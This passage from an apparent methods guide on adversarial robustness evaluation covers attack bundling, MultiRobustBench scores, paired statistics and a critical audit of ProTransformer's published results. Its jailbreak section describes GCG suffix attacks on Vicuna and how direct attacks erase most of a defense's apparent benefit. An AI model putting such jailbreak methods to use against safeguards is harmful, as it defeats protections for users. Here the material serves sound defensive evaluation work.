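With $c=100$, this gives 20 to 60. With $c=90$, the range narrows to 30 to 60, because the ten inputs the model already got wrong can't survive either attack.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme case of this. If each of $n$ attacks breaks a different one of $n$ inputs, the worst attack has an error rate of only $1/n$, although every input can be broken. Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, selects the most successful attack for each input before calculating the error rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same, but observe that the worst single attack often comes very close to the bundled result. In an example from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), a model with 91.1% clean accuracy kept 64.1% under $L_\infty$ attacks and 60.8% under $L_1$ attacks. From these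 separate accuracies, a reader could infer only that between 33.8% and 60.8% of inputs survived both types of attack. The measured figure was 59.4%.

| What you want to know | Number to use |
|---|---|
| How often the model is right if each attack is equally common | Average accuracy over attacks |
| How it does against someone who must use one attack on every input | Accuracy under the worst single attack |
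| How it does against someone who can pick an attack for each input | Share of inputs that survive all attacks |

The last row is usually the right one for security, and *RAMP* (2024) uses it as the main measure of robustness to several norms. It doesn't cover an attacker who applies several kinds of change to the same image, one after another. *Position* treats that as a separate goal and considers it realistic for images.

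Bundling works only for attacks on one model and one set of inputs, so it can't combine a result on photographs with a result on sentences. It also assumes that the attacker can try every attack and see which works. For a model with random components, Goodfellow suggests choosing the attacked input that does best on average over repeated runs, since one success may be luck.

All three numbers are also averages over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. If those are all pictures of one class, a serious failure won't show in the average, so it helps to list robust accuracy by class as well.

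### MultiRobustBench

The largest attempt to turn many attacks into one ranking is by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations:

- $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, with limits up to 30, 2.5 and 0.1
- StAdv and elastic attacks, which shift pixels to new positions
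- ReColor, which changes colors
- two attacks on an image's JPEG encoding
- attacks limited by LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's internal features that matches human judgments of similarity better than the usual norms do

To allow for differences in difficulty between attacks, Dai and colleagues compare each model with a specialist, much as UAR does. For every attack $P$, they adversarially trained three copies of ResNet-18 on that attack and took their average accuracy as $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$. The competitiveness ratio of a model $h$ is its accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, either averaged over all attacks or at its lowest:

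$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The set $K$ contains the 180 attacks and the case of no attack. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy in one case where the specialist has 80%, and 10% in another where the specialist has 40%. The ratios are 75% and 25%, so the average is 50% and the worst is 25%. UAR would sum the accuracies before dividing, which gives 70/120, or 58%.

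The two rankings have different leaders:

| Ranking | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Trained on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks with learned noise and extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Worst case | Trained on LPIPS attacks, with a penalty for changing its outputs between attacked copies | 72.47% | 3.30 |

The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth by average score and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. A worst-case score of 3.30 means that some attack leaves the model with about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy. Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. A model that gave the same answer every time would top this ranking, because it would be right on 10% of images under any attack. Since no specialist's accuracy can exceed 100%, its score would be at least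 10.

Training for more epochs on LPIPS attacks raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because the models became less robust to elastic attacks.

The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether robustness collapses when an attack differs slightly from those used in training. It uses the specialist's error rate $s(P)$ as the difficulty of an attack and finds the steepest change in accuracy between a training attack $P_1$ and any other attack $P_2$ of similar difficulty:

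$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le 3\%}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

A lower stability constant is better, but two attacks of nearly equal difficulty can make the constant very large. The defense that ranks first on worst-case performance has a constant of 4,947. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so the two attacks that produced this figure must have differed in difficulty by no more than about 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. Retraining the specialists would probably change which attacks are nearly tied, and therefore the constant. MultiRobustBench's website advises comparing constants only among defenses trained on the same kinds of attack, but this doesn't remove the problem.

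Researchers still use the benchmark. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, compared their training method with an existing entry on each of four architectures:

| Architecture | Existing entry, average CR | New method, average CR | Training compute, existing and new (petaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.74 | 61.87 | 39.0 and 28.3 |
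| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 52.17 | 51.89 | 6.0 and 6.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.54 | 61.05 | 621.0 and 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.49 | 57.17 | 457.0 and 94.8 |

They describe this as competitive or superior robustness across architectures. The new method is ahead on one of the four architectures, so its gain isn't consistent. Its real advantage is efficiency, since on WRN-28-10 it comes within 2.5 points using a twelfth of the computation.

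A newer score, the Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues, avoids both fixed limits and specialists. For each image, they find the smallest change that fools each model and keep the largest of these distances. These distances define an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. A defense's score is the area under its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation limit, as a percentage of the imaginary model's area. The model in the earlier table that was trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks scores 87.7 under that norm, the highest of 20 CIFAR-10 models, but 25.5 under $L_1$.

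This index combines the results for all limits within a norm but scores each norm separately. It also depends on which models are in the pool, so adding one very robust model can lower the other models' scores. All the attacks use gradients, so the index is unreliable for defenses that mask gradients.

### How precise each gain is

A test set is a sample, so another 1,000 inputs would give a slightly different gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models input by input. The same images are often hard for both models, so a paired comparison cancels out much of the shared variation.

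Suppose 400 of 1,000 inputs survive on the undefended model and 430 on the defended one. The unpaired 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points. Now suppose the saved results show that 60 inputs survive only on the defended model and 30 only on the undefended one. Calling these counts $b$ and $c$, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 0.94 points here. The interval shrinks to 1.2 to 4.8 points and no longer includes zero. The experiment is the same, but only someone who saved the result for every input can do the second calculation.

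Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. For robust accuracy, the number depends on how often only one of the two models is correct under attack. If that happens on 10% of inputs, about 860 inputs are enough, but at 30% the test needs about 2,600. A defense that corrects many predictions but also breaks many others therefore needs a larger test set.

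These formulas assume independent inputs, but questions about the same passage, frames from the same video and nodes in the same graph are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 without. A study that tests 1,000 nodes from one graph may therefore have much less evidence than 1,000 independent inputs would provide.

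None of this accounts for randomness in training. Training with a different random seed produces a different model, and the gain may change. If three seeds give gains of 4, 1 and −2 points, the mean is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 8, regardless of the number of test inputs. Wang and colleagues report means of five runs, which helps. But removing one component of their method lowered average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.79% to 51.42%, and without the spread of the five runs, readers can't tell whether that component matters.

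With many cells, some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison that the evaluator ran, including those left out of the paper. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the defense had no effect. With 16 cells, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/16, the next below 0.05/15, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to several models at once, which suits a table of rival defenses.

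The opposite mistake is to demand significance in every cell. If the defense helps everywhere and each of 16 independent cells has an 80% chance of showing a significant gain, all 16 will do so only about 3% of the time. It is more sensible to report whether the measured gain is positive in every cell, how many intervals exclude zero, and whether any lie entirely below zero.

### Sixteen gains from four backbones

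Suppose a defense shows a gain in all 16 combinations of four backbones and four attacks. The sign test gives the probability of this result if a fair coin toss decided each combination. That probability is $0.5^{16}$, or about 0.000015, which looks like very strong evidence.

But the four cells for one backbone share a trained model, and often the same test inputs. If that model happens to be slightly more robust than its undefended version, it will probably do better under all four attacks. In the extreme case, only the four backbones are independent, and the probability is $0.5^4$, or 0.0625. A fifth independent backbone would halve this figure, but more attacks on the same backbones can't lower it.

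The size of the gain has the same problem. These invented results are all positive:

| Backbone | Gain under each of four attacks (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 | 1 |

The overall mean gain is 4.25 points. Its 95% interval is 2.5 to 6.0 if we treat the 16 cells as independent measurements, and −1.5 to 10.0 if we treat the four backbone means as the measurements. The wider interval is right for claims about backbones in general, because the gains vary far more between backbones than between attacks.

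A mixed-effects model handles this without throwing away the individual cells. It describes each gain as a sum:

$$\text{gain}_{b,a}=\mu+u_b+v_a+e_{b,a}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall gain, $u_b$ is how much more or less backbone $b$ benefits than average, $v_a$ is the corresponding difference for attack $a$, and $e_{b,a}$ is the residual. The software estimates how widely the $u$ and $v$ terms vary and widens the interval for $\mu$ accordingly. The method works with a few missing cells and can also estimate the gain on an untested backbone. For the invented results, a simple calculation from the backbone means gives a range of −8.5 to 17 points for that gain, so testing four backbones gives little information about a fifth.

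The cluster bootstrap is simpler. It draws four backbones at random from the four tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all the cells of each. It calculates the mean gain, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of those means as the interval. With so few backbones, though, the interval can be much too narrow. All four backbone means in the table are positive, so every possible draw has a positive mean and the interval can never include zero. Ten or more backbones would make the interval much more trustworthy.

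Both methods need gains measured in the same unit, so the evaluator has to run them separately in each domain and then check whether the defense met its stated threshold in every domain. Neither method can detect that the attacks were too weak.

### One configuration for every cell

Most defenses have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of passes through a layer. It's tempting to try several and print the best result in each cell:

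| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 32% | 25% |
| Setting 1 | **40%** | 20% |
| Setting 2 | 30% | **35%** |

Each setting in the table helps in one domain and does harm in the other. The bold gains of 8 points on images and 10 on text come from different settings, so no defense in the table achieves both.

Choosing the best setting separately for each cell also creates gains from noise. Suppose a defense has no effect, and the evaluator tries ten settings whose measured gains are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. At least one setting will show a gain in a given cell with probability 99.9%, and in all 16 cells with probability 98% if the cells are also independent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average reported gain will be about 2.3 points.

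The evaluator should use one configuration, chosen on held-out data before the test. The held-out inputs should differ from the test inputs and, for a claim about unforeseen attacks, the held-out attacks should differ from the test attacks. A developer may reasonably need different settings for text and images. The evaluator can then test a fixed tuning procedure that uses only held-out data, and the claim should describe that procedure rather than say that one setting works everywhere. Settings must never depend on the test attack, because a developer deploying a model doesn't know which attack it will face. Rival defenses should get the same number of tuning attempts.

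Selection can also enter through the choice of training checkpoint. Dai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Doing this for the specialists makes the comparison slightly harder for the 16 defended models. But they did the same with a ResNet-18 trained on extra data, whose average score of 69.14 they call better than any on the leaderboard. They also tested it with weaker $L_p$ attacks and warn that such scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The checkpoint selection and weaker attacks could easily account for its 1.4-point lead.

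Papers can report results for the chosen configuration and also show how much the choice matters. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) plots the share of tuning runs that reached each level of accuracy under attacks from three norms combined. In one comparison, its method exceeded 50% accuracy in about 40% of runs. A defense that works at one setting in fifty is much harder to use than one that works at most settings, even if their best results are equal.

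### A reporting template

A report on the whole grid should start with these items:

- the claim as written before the first run, with its thresholds
- the single configuration or tuning procedure, the data used to choose it, and how many configurations the developers tried
- the number of planned cells, and how many showed a gain, showed a loss or failed to finish
- the number of training seeds, and which cells share a model, a dataset or test inputs
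- the overall gain within each domain, with an interval that allows for this sharing

Then comes one row for every planned cell. The entries here are invented, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that survive all attacks allowed in that cell:

| Cell | Clean accuracy, undefended → defended | Robust accuracy, undefended → defended | Gain (95% interval) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
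| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 1/255 | 98% → 97% | 35% → 44% | +9 (7 to 11) | 1.4 times |
| BERT, AG News, 10% of words | 94% → 93% | 20% → 22% | +2 (0 to 4) | 1.3 times |
| Graphormer, CLUSTER, 1% of links | 78% → 77% | 47% → 44% | −3 (−7 to 1) | 2.0 times |
| RoBERTa, AG News, 10% of words | 95% → not finished | 24% → not finished | Out of memory twice | Not measured |

This defense showed a gain in two of the four planned cells and a loss in one, and the fourth crashed. Leaving out the crash would make it a gain in two of three, and leaving out the loss as well would make the gain look consistent.

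The table should include running time because slowness is a drawback in itself and can distort the test. If the evaluator limits each attack to ten hours and the defended model takes twice as long per step, the attack on it completes half as many steps. The evaluator should use the same number of steps, restarts and queries for both models, even if attacking the defended one then takes twenty hours. The report should also give the extra training time, so that readers can judge whether spending the same computation on ordinary adversarial training would have helped more.

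## Checking a published claim: robust attention in text, images and graphs

Hou and colleagues presented ProTransformer at NeurIPS 2024 as a replacement attention layer that makes existing models more robust across tasks, attacks, backbones and data domains, without retraining. Testing a claim this broad requires nearly all the checks described so far. The researchers also published results for dozens of individual settings, so readers can trace many of the headline figures to specific settings.

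### How the layer discounts outlying tokens

Hou and colleagues replace the squared distances that ordinary attention minimizes with another penalty $\rho$ on the distance between the output $z$ and each value vector $v_j$:

$$\min_z\ \sum_j a_j\,\rho\big(\lVert v_j-z\rVert\big).$$

The paper tests four penalties. The $\ell_1$ penalty grows in proportion to the distance. The Huber penalty is quadratic up to a distance $\delta$ and linear beyond it. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) starts like $\ell_1$ but is constant beyond a distance $\gamma$, so tokens farther away than that no longer affect the output. Huber-MCP is quadratic near zero and constant at large distances.

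There is no direct formula for the minimum, so the layer approaches it in several passes. As a function of the squared distance, each penalty is concave, which means that its graph never rises above a tangent line. Replacing the penalty with its tangent at the current distances gives an upper bound that is again a weighted sum of squares. The minimum of that bound is a new weighted average:

$$z^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\rho'(d_j)}{2d_j},\qquad d_j=\lVert v_j-z^{(k)}\rVert.$$

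The bound equals the true objective at the current output, so a pass can never make the objective worse. For MCP, the weight is proportional to $\max(1/d_j-1/\gamma,\,0)$. The code starts from the ordinary attention output and repeats four lines $K$ times:

1. Compute the distance from the current output to every value vector.
2. Turn the distances into weights, replacing negative weights with zero.
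3. Multiply these by the attention weights and rescale the products to sum to one.
4. Take the average of the values under the new weights as the next output.

If four tokens have equal attention and values of 1, 1, 1 and 9, ordinary attention outputs 3. With $\gamma=4$, the first three values are 2 away from that output and get weights of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The fourth is 6 away and gets a weight of zero, so the output becomes 1 after one pass. If the attacker raises the last value only to 4, the layer keeps the token but reduces its influence. The output then goes from 1.75 to 1.17, 1.02 and 1.002 over three passes.

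The layer takes the attention weights $a_j$ as given, though, so it can drop the wrong tokens. Suppose the token with value 9 also receives 70% of the attention. Ordinary attention outputs 6.6, which is 5.6 away from the unaltered tokens and 2.4 away from the altered one, so the layer drops the three unaltered tokens and outputs 9. An attacker who knows about the defense could try to cause this.

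Real attacks on text seem to produce less extreme outliers than the 9 in the example. In BERT on film reviews, the squared distance of altered tokens from the clean output ranged from 6.2 to 8.1 across layers. The distance is therefore roughly 2.5 to 2.8, below the default cutoff of 4, so a typical altered token has less influence on the average but still contributes to it.

The defaults are $K=3$, $\gamma=4$ and $\delta=1$, but Hou and colleagues tune $\gamma$ or $\delta$ for each experiment. Three passes raise BERT's average running time on AG News from 6.14 to 14.34 milliseconds.

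### The published results

The fullest grid is for AG News, with four models from the BERT family and four attacks. These are the gains in accuracy under attack with MCP, in percentage points:

| Backbone | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +28.3 | +15.7 | +20.6 | +27.2 | +0.8 |
| BERT | +19.5 | +16.6 | +14.3 | +13.1 | −1.0 |
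| DistilBERT | +16.1 | +15.1 | +4.3 | +14.0 | +0.4 |
| RoBERTa | +11.4 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +5.4 | +0.3 |

All 16 cells show a gain, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. BERT with the new layer did about as well under TextFooler as BERT trained with FreeLB (39.2% and 38.0%). Combining the layer with adversarial training on examples generated by TextFooler raised the result from 39.2% to 56.8%.

Here are the main results outside AG News:

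| Model and data | Attack | Undefended | With the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | The same four, in the same order | 11.8, 11.3, 32.8, 26.4% | 22.1, 44.6, 55.5, 56.3% |
| DistilBERT, RTE | The same four | 7.9, 3.6, 18.4, 12.3% | 28.2, 14.4, 33.6, 24.2% |
| T5, SST-2 | TextFooler on the instruction, 12 words | 29.7% | 61.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 34.61, 1.83, 0.26% | 77.39, 48.11, 33.40% |
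| ViT, ImageNet | PGD at 1/255 | 30.2% | 65.6% |
| GAT, Cora-ML | PGD on 40% of links | 56.7% | 66.5% |
| GAT, Citeseer | PGD on 40% of links | 41.2% | 57.7% |

T5 is a text-generating model from Google. GAT is a graph attention network, which restricts attention to a node's neighbors. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks. The paper also reports a 17.8-point gain for the language model LLaMA and an average 10.4-point drop in jailbreak success against the chatbot Vicuna.

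The text experiments use three classification tasks, four backbones and four attacks, but the tables cover only 24 of the 48 possible combinations because IMDB and RTE each have only one defended backbone.

### Text classifiers

The following comparisons come from matching the paper's headline figures with its ablation tables, which vary one setting at a time. Hou and colleagues do not make these comparisons themselves.

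For BERT on AG News, the headline row combines results from different settings, but this hardly matters. Its 39.2% accuracy under TextFooler matches the result for five passes, while its clean accuracy of 93.2% matches the result for three. With three passes throughout, the gains under the four attacks would be 18.1, 14.1, 14.3 and 11.9 points. All nine distinct MCP settings in the ablation table also beat undefended BERT under TextFooler.

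The IMDB row combines results from at least three settings. At the default setting, the gains under the four attacks are 4.7, 15.3, 22.7 and 24.3 points, an average of about 17 instead of the headline's 24. Every MCP setting listed for IMDB still beats undefended BERT under all four attacks.

RTE has a more serious mismatch. The headline row combines the clean accuracy from $\gamma=0.2$ (63.3%) with the accuracy under TextFooler from $\gamma=0.4$ (28.2%). Accuracy under attack is only 9.4% at $\gamma=0.2$, and clean accuracy at $\gamma=0.4$ is 56.0%, which isn't far above guessing on a two-class task. The headline row's attack success rate of 49.7% also implies a clean accuracy of about 56%. The fairest choice in the table is probably $\gamma=0.3$, with 62.4% clean and 20.6% under attack, which reduces the gain under attack from 20.3 points to 12.7.

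These attacks query the defended model itself, which makes the text evidence much better than a transfer test. TextFooler used more queries on average against the defended ALBERT than against the ordinary one (418 versus 316), so it did not stop early. However, none of the four attacks used the layer's gradients, and a white-box attack on text might find failures they missed.

The size of the gain also depends on which word swaps the attacker may use. The paper's default for TextFooler is a word similarity of at least 0.5, with no limit on the share of words changed. For ALBERT on AG News, tighter limits give smaller gains:

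| Limit on TextFooler | Undefended | With the new layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.6% | 48.9% | 28.3 |
| Similarity at least 0.7 | 40.1% | 61.6% | 21.5 |
| Similarity at least 0.9 | 79.0% | 82.7% | 3.7 |
| At most 30% of words | 34.5% | 49.7% | 15.2 |
| At most 10% of words | 64.7% | 67.6% | 2.9 |

Morris and colleagues chose 0.9 as one of their similarity thresholds after asking people which changes preserve meaning. The gain is smaller at that threshold partly because few failures are left to prevent. Even so, much of the 28.3 points may come from resisting swaps that readers would reject.

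The 16 AG News cells also share backbones. If we average the gains within each backbone first, the overall mean is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 25.7. This still assumes that the backbones are independent, although DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT. The interval is wide but above zero, so a real benefit for BERT-style classifiers under these attacks seems likely.

### Language models and jailbreaks

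On T5, the attack changes the instruction instead of the review. In the table above, the defended model is two points behind the ordinary one when the attacker may change up to three words. The two are level at four words, and the defended model leads by 31.7 points at twelve. The gain therefore isn't consistent across perturbation limits, though the early deficit may be noise. Every accuracy in the T5 table is a multiple of 1/101, which suggests a test on 101 sentences, so a two-point gap would be two sentences. All these sentences share one instruction, so a single rewording can also shift the whole result by chance.

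MCP and $\ell_1$ reduced LLaMA's clean accuracy too much, so Hou and colleagues switched to penalties that behave like ordinary attention at small distances. Huber did best under TextBugger, while Huber-MCP did best under TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

The most striking result is that adding a Huber layer at $\delta=0.1$ to Vicuna cut the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) from 91.8% to 1.8%. GCG is an attack that searches for a meaningless suffix to add to a harmful request. But it built the suffixes on ordinary Vicuna, so the 91.8% comes from a white-box attack and the 1.8% only from a transfer attack.

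Such suffixes are fragile. SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters copies of the prompt and combines the answers, reduced success on ordinary Vicuna to 0.9% by swapping 5% of the characters. When GCG attacked the defended model directly, most of the benefit disappeared:

| Vicuna version | Transferred suffixes | Direct attack, 12 queries | Direct attack, 20 queries | Average reduction, 12 to 20 queries |
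|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 61.4% | 87.4% | |
| $\delta=0.1$ | 1.8% | not tested | not tested | |
| $\delta=0.3$ | 21.8% | 60.2% | 78.6% | 6.0 points |
| $\delta=0.5$ | 36.4% | 60.8% | 82.4% | 6.6 points |
| $\delta=0.7$ | not listed | 50.7% | 82.4% | 9.7 points |
| Best setting at each query count | | 50.7% | 78.6% | 10.4 points |

The 10.4 points in the abstract come from the last row, which switches from $\delta=0.7$ to $\delta=0.3$ as the number of queries grows, something no deployed model could do. The best single setting has an average advantage of 9.7 points, but the advantage shrinks from 10.7 points at 12 queries to 5.0 at 20. Attack success was still rising at 20 queries, so the attack had not converged.

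The rows may not cover the same requests. The rounded percentages for the direct attack are consistent with 207 requests for ordinary Vicuna and 103, 102 and 227 for the three defended versions. If these counts are right, some of the differences between rows could come from which requests each run included.

Hou and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained none of ten refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The jailbreak tables include no harmless requests, so we can't tell from them whether a setting makes Vicuna refuse everything. This gap matters most for $\delta=0.1$, which changes the ordinary attention output more than any other setting in the table.

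### Image classifiers

The CIFAR-10 result is the largest gain in the paper and the hardest to accept as it stands. The headline row combines four settings, shown here in bold:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 98.74% | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
| Headline row | 98.40% | 77.39% | 48.11% | 33.40% |
| $K=3$, $\gamma=2$ | **98.40%** | 56.41% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
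| $K=6$, $\gamma=4$ | 92.56% | **77.39%** | 43.34% | 28.94% |
| $K=8$, $\gamma=4$ | 91.36% | 76.16% | 47.22% | **33.40%** |
| $K=9$, $\gamma=4$ | 90.76% | 75.56% | **48.11%** | 33.17% |

The layer's settings with high robust accuracy lower clean accuracy by six to eight points, probably because each extra pass moves the output further from what the later layers were trained on. The headline row suggests a drop of only a third of a point, but the one setting with that drop has 6.19% accuracy at 4/255, not 48.11%.

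However, a single setting could support most of the robustness claim, since eight passes come within 1.3 points of the headline result at every limit. An honest version of the row would use that setting throughout and list 91.36% in the clean column. By the paper's formula, eight passes also need 8.5 times the basic operations of ordinary attention, whereas the paper bases its efficiency claim on three passes being enough.

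The second problem is that the measured robustness itself may be wrong. These are accuracies at 1/255, with $\gamma=4$ for the defended models:

| Model | FGSM (one step) | PGD (seven steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 60.43% | 34.61% |
| 2 passes | 55.49% | 39.04% |
| 3 passes | 67.03% | 65.15% |
| 4 passes | 72.71% | 74.72% |
| 5 passes | 74.35% | 76.75% |
| 6 passes | 76.01% | 77.39% |

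On the undefended model, PGD lowers accuracy by 26 points more than FGSM does. This gap shrinks as the layer makes more passes, and at four passes FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does. This reversal is a warning sign of gradient masking, which the MCP cutoff and the repeated passes could both cause.

A badly chosen step size could also explain the reversal. The appendix lists seven PGD steps of 0.00784, or about 2/255 each. At a limit of 1/255, each step is twice the limit, so it moves every color value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its allowed range, and the attack can't test values in between. If PGD starts from the original image, its first step produces exactly the FGSM image, so the later steps must have turned some successful attacks back into failures.

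The oversized step can't be the only cause, since the same attack worked well on the undefended ViT. Under either explanation, 77.39% is too high. FGSM alone lowers the bound to 76.01%, and counting only the images classified correctly under both attacks could lower it further. At 4/255 and 8/255, the step size is more reasonable and PGD is stronger than FGSM, as expected, but seven steps are still very few for testing a defense that may distort gradients.

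### Graphs

The graph results hold up better. The Cora-ML headline row also mixes settings, but one pass with $\gamma=1$ does about as well at every limit:

| Share of links changed | GAT | Headline | $K=1$, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| 30% | 60.5% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

Hou and colleagues averaged these results over five random data splits and describe the attack as adaptive. The gain at 40% is 9.6 points with a single setting, far more than the spread between splits, which is about one point for each model. Whenever the attacker changed any links, the layer also did at least as well as SoftMedian, an earlier defense that discounts neighbors far from the median.

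The attack was the standard PGD for graphs, and it did not replace the MCP cutoff with a smooth approximation. Many earlier graph defenses appeared robust until Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them, so this gain needs to be tested with such an attack too. The gain was shown for only one kind of attention network, not for the graph transformers that Foth and colleagues attacked.

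### One layer, many settings

Across domains, the phrase "plug-and-play" hides a lot of tuning:

| Model and data | Settings behind the reported gain |
|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | MCP, $\gamma=4$, three or five passes |
| DistilBERT, RTE under TextFooler | MCP, $\gamma=0.4$ |
| T5, SST-2 | MCP, $\gamma=3$, four passes |
| Vicuna | Huber, $\delta=0.1$ for transferred suffixes, 0.3 and 0.7 for direct attacks |
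| ViT, CIFAR-10 under PGD | MCP, $\gamma=4$, six to nine passes |
| GAT, Cora-ML under attack | MCP, $\gamma=1$ or $2$, one or three passes |

Some tuning is reasonable, because value vectors differ in length between models, so a cutoff of 4 doesn't have the same effect in each. Hou and colleagues also state their rule for choosing a layer, which is to use MCP for small and medium models such as BERT and ViT, and Huber or Huber-MCP for large ones such as LLaMA and Vicuna. But they describe no held-out data for choosing the cutoff or the number of passes. The evidence therefore supports a family of related layers, each tuned to its model and sometimes to its attack, but not yet a single configuration that helps everywhere.

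No independent team seems to have re-evaluated ProTransformer. As of March 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where one co-author works, listed one citation in the Scopus database for the paper by Hou and colleagues. Much of this checking was possible only because the paper includes detailed ablations, and others could use the released code to run the missing attacks.

### Evidence from three related defenses

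Three other modified attention layers show how much the choice of attack can matter. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) treats attention as an estimate of an unknown function from noisy samples, and gives less weight to tokens whose keys and values are unusual. *Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Teo and colleagues, 2024) changes the attention scores by rescaling each coordinate of the queries and keys according to how much the values vary along it from one layer to the next. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) gives every key the same length, so that a token can't attract attention from all queries just by having a long key.

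Elliptical Attention and QUEST change how attention weights are computed, while ProTransformer starts from the existing weights. All three teams trained small vision transformers with their new layers on ImageNet and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table gives the gain over ordinary attention, in percentage points. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores on randomly changed images.

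| Defense and source | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best kernel method under PGD, Han and colleagues | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | not reported |
| Elliptical, Nielsen and colleagues | 2.0 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Elliptical, rerun by Govindarajan and colleagues | 1.7 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| QUEST, Govindarajan and colleagues | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

In every row that includes AutoAttack, the gain is smallest under that attack. Elliptical Attention's advantage falls from 8.2 points under SPSA to 1.4 under AutoAttack, and another team's rerun found the same pattern. The rerun also found that its clean accuracy was one point below that of ordinary attention, whereas the original paper had reported a slight improvement. Without AutoAttack results for the kernel methods, it is hard to know how much of their gain would remain. The median-of-means kernel method also samples tokens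 at random, so an attack on it should average gradients over the samples.

ProTransformer's image results include neither SPSA nor AutoAttack. Its gain on ImageNet under PGD at 1/255 is 35.4 points, more than ten times any PGD gain in the table. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison isn't direct, but a gain so far above the usual range for modified attention should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

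### Tests that would settle the image claim

The defended and ordinary ViT have identical parameters, so the ordinary model is about as good a substitute for a transfer attack as an attacker could hope for. An evaluator could follow the procedure given earlier for modified attention, including AutoAttack, with these choices for ProTransformer:

1. Fix one setting, such as $K=8$ and $\gamma=4$, and report its clean accuracy beside its robust accuracy at all three limits.
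2. Run PGD with steps of about a quarter of the limit, several restarts and at least 100 steps, and include the FGSM image as a starting point.
3. Hold the weights $w_j$ fixed when computing gradients, as one way of smoothing the backward pass.
4. Add a term to the attack's loss that draws attention toward altered patches, to find out whether an attacker can make the layer discard the unaltered ones.

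The result at 4/255 would be the most informative, since the undefended ViT's accuracy there is only 1.83% and the eight-pass model's is 47.22%. If accuracy levels off near 47%, the layer provides substantial robustness while lowering clean accuracy by about seven points, a remarkable result without adversarial training. If it falls to a few percent, the published gain came mostly from the attack. An accuracy in between, say 15%, would still be a real improvement, but much smaller than the published one.
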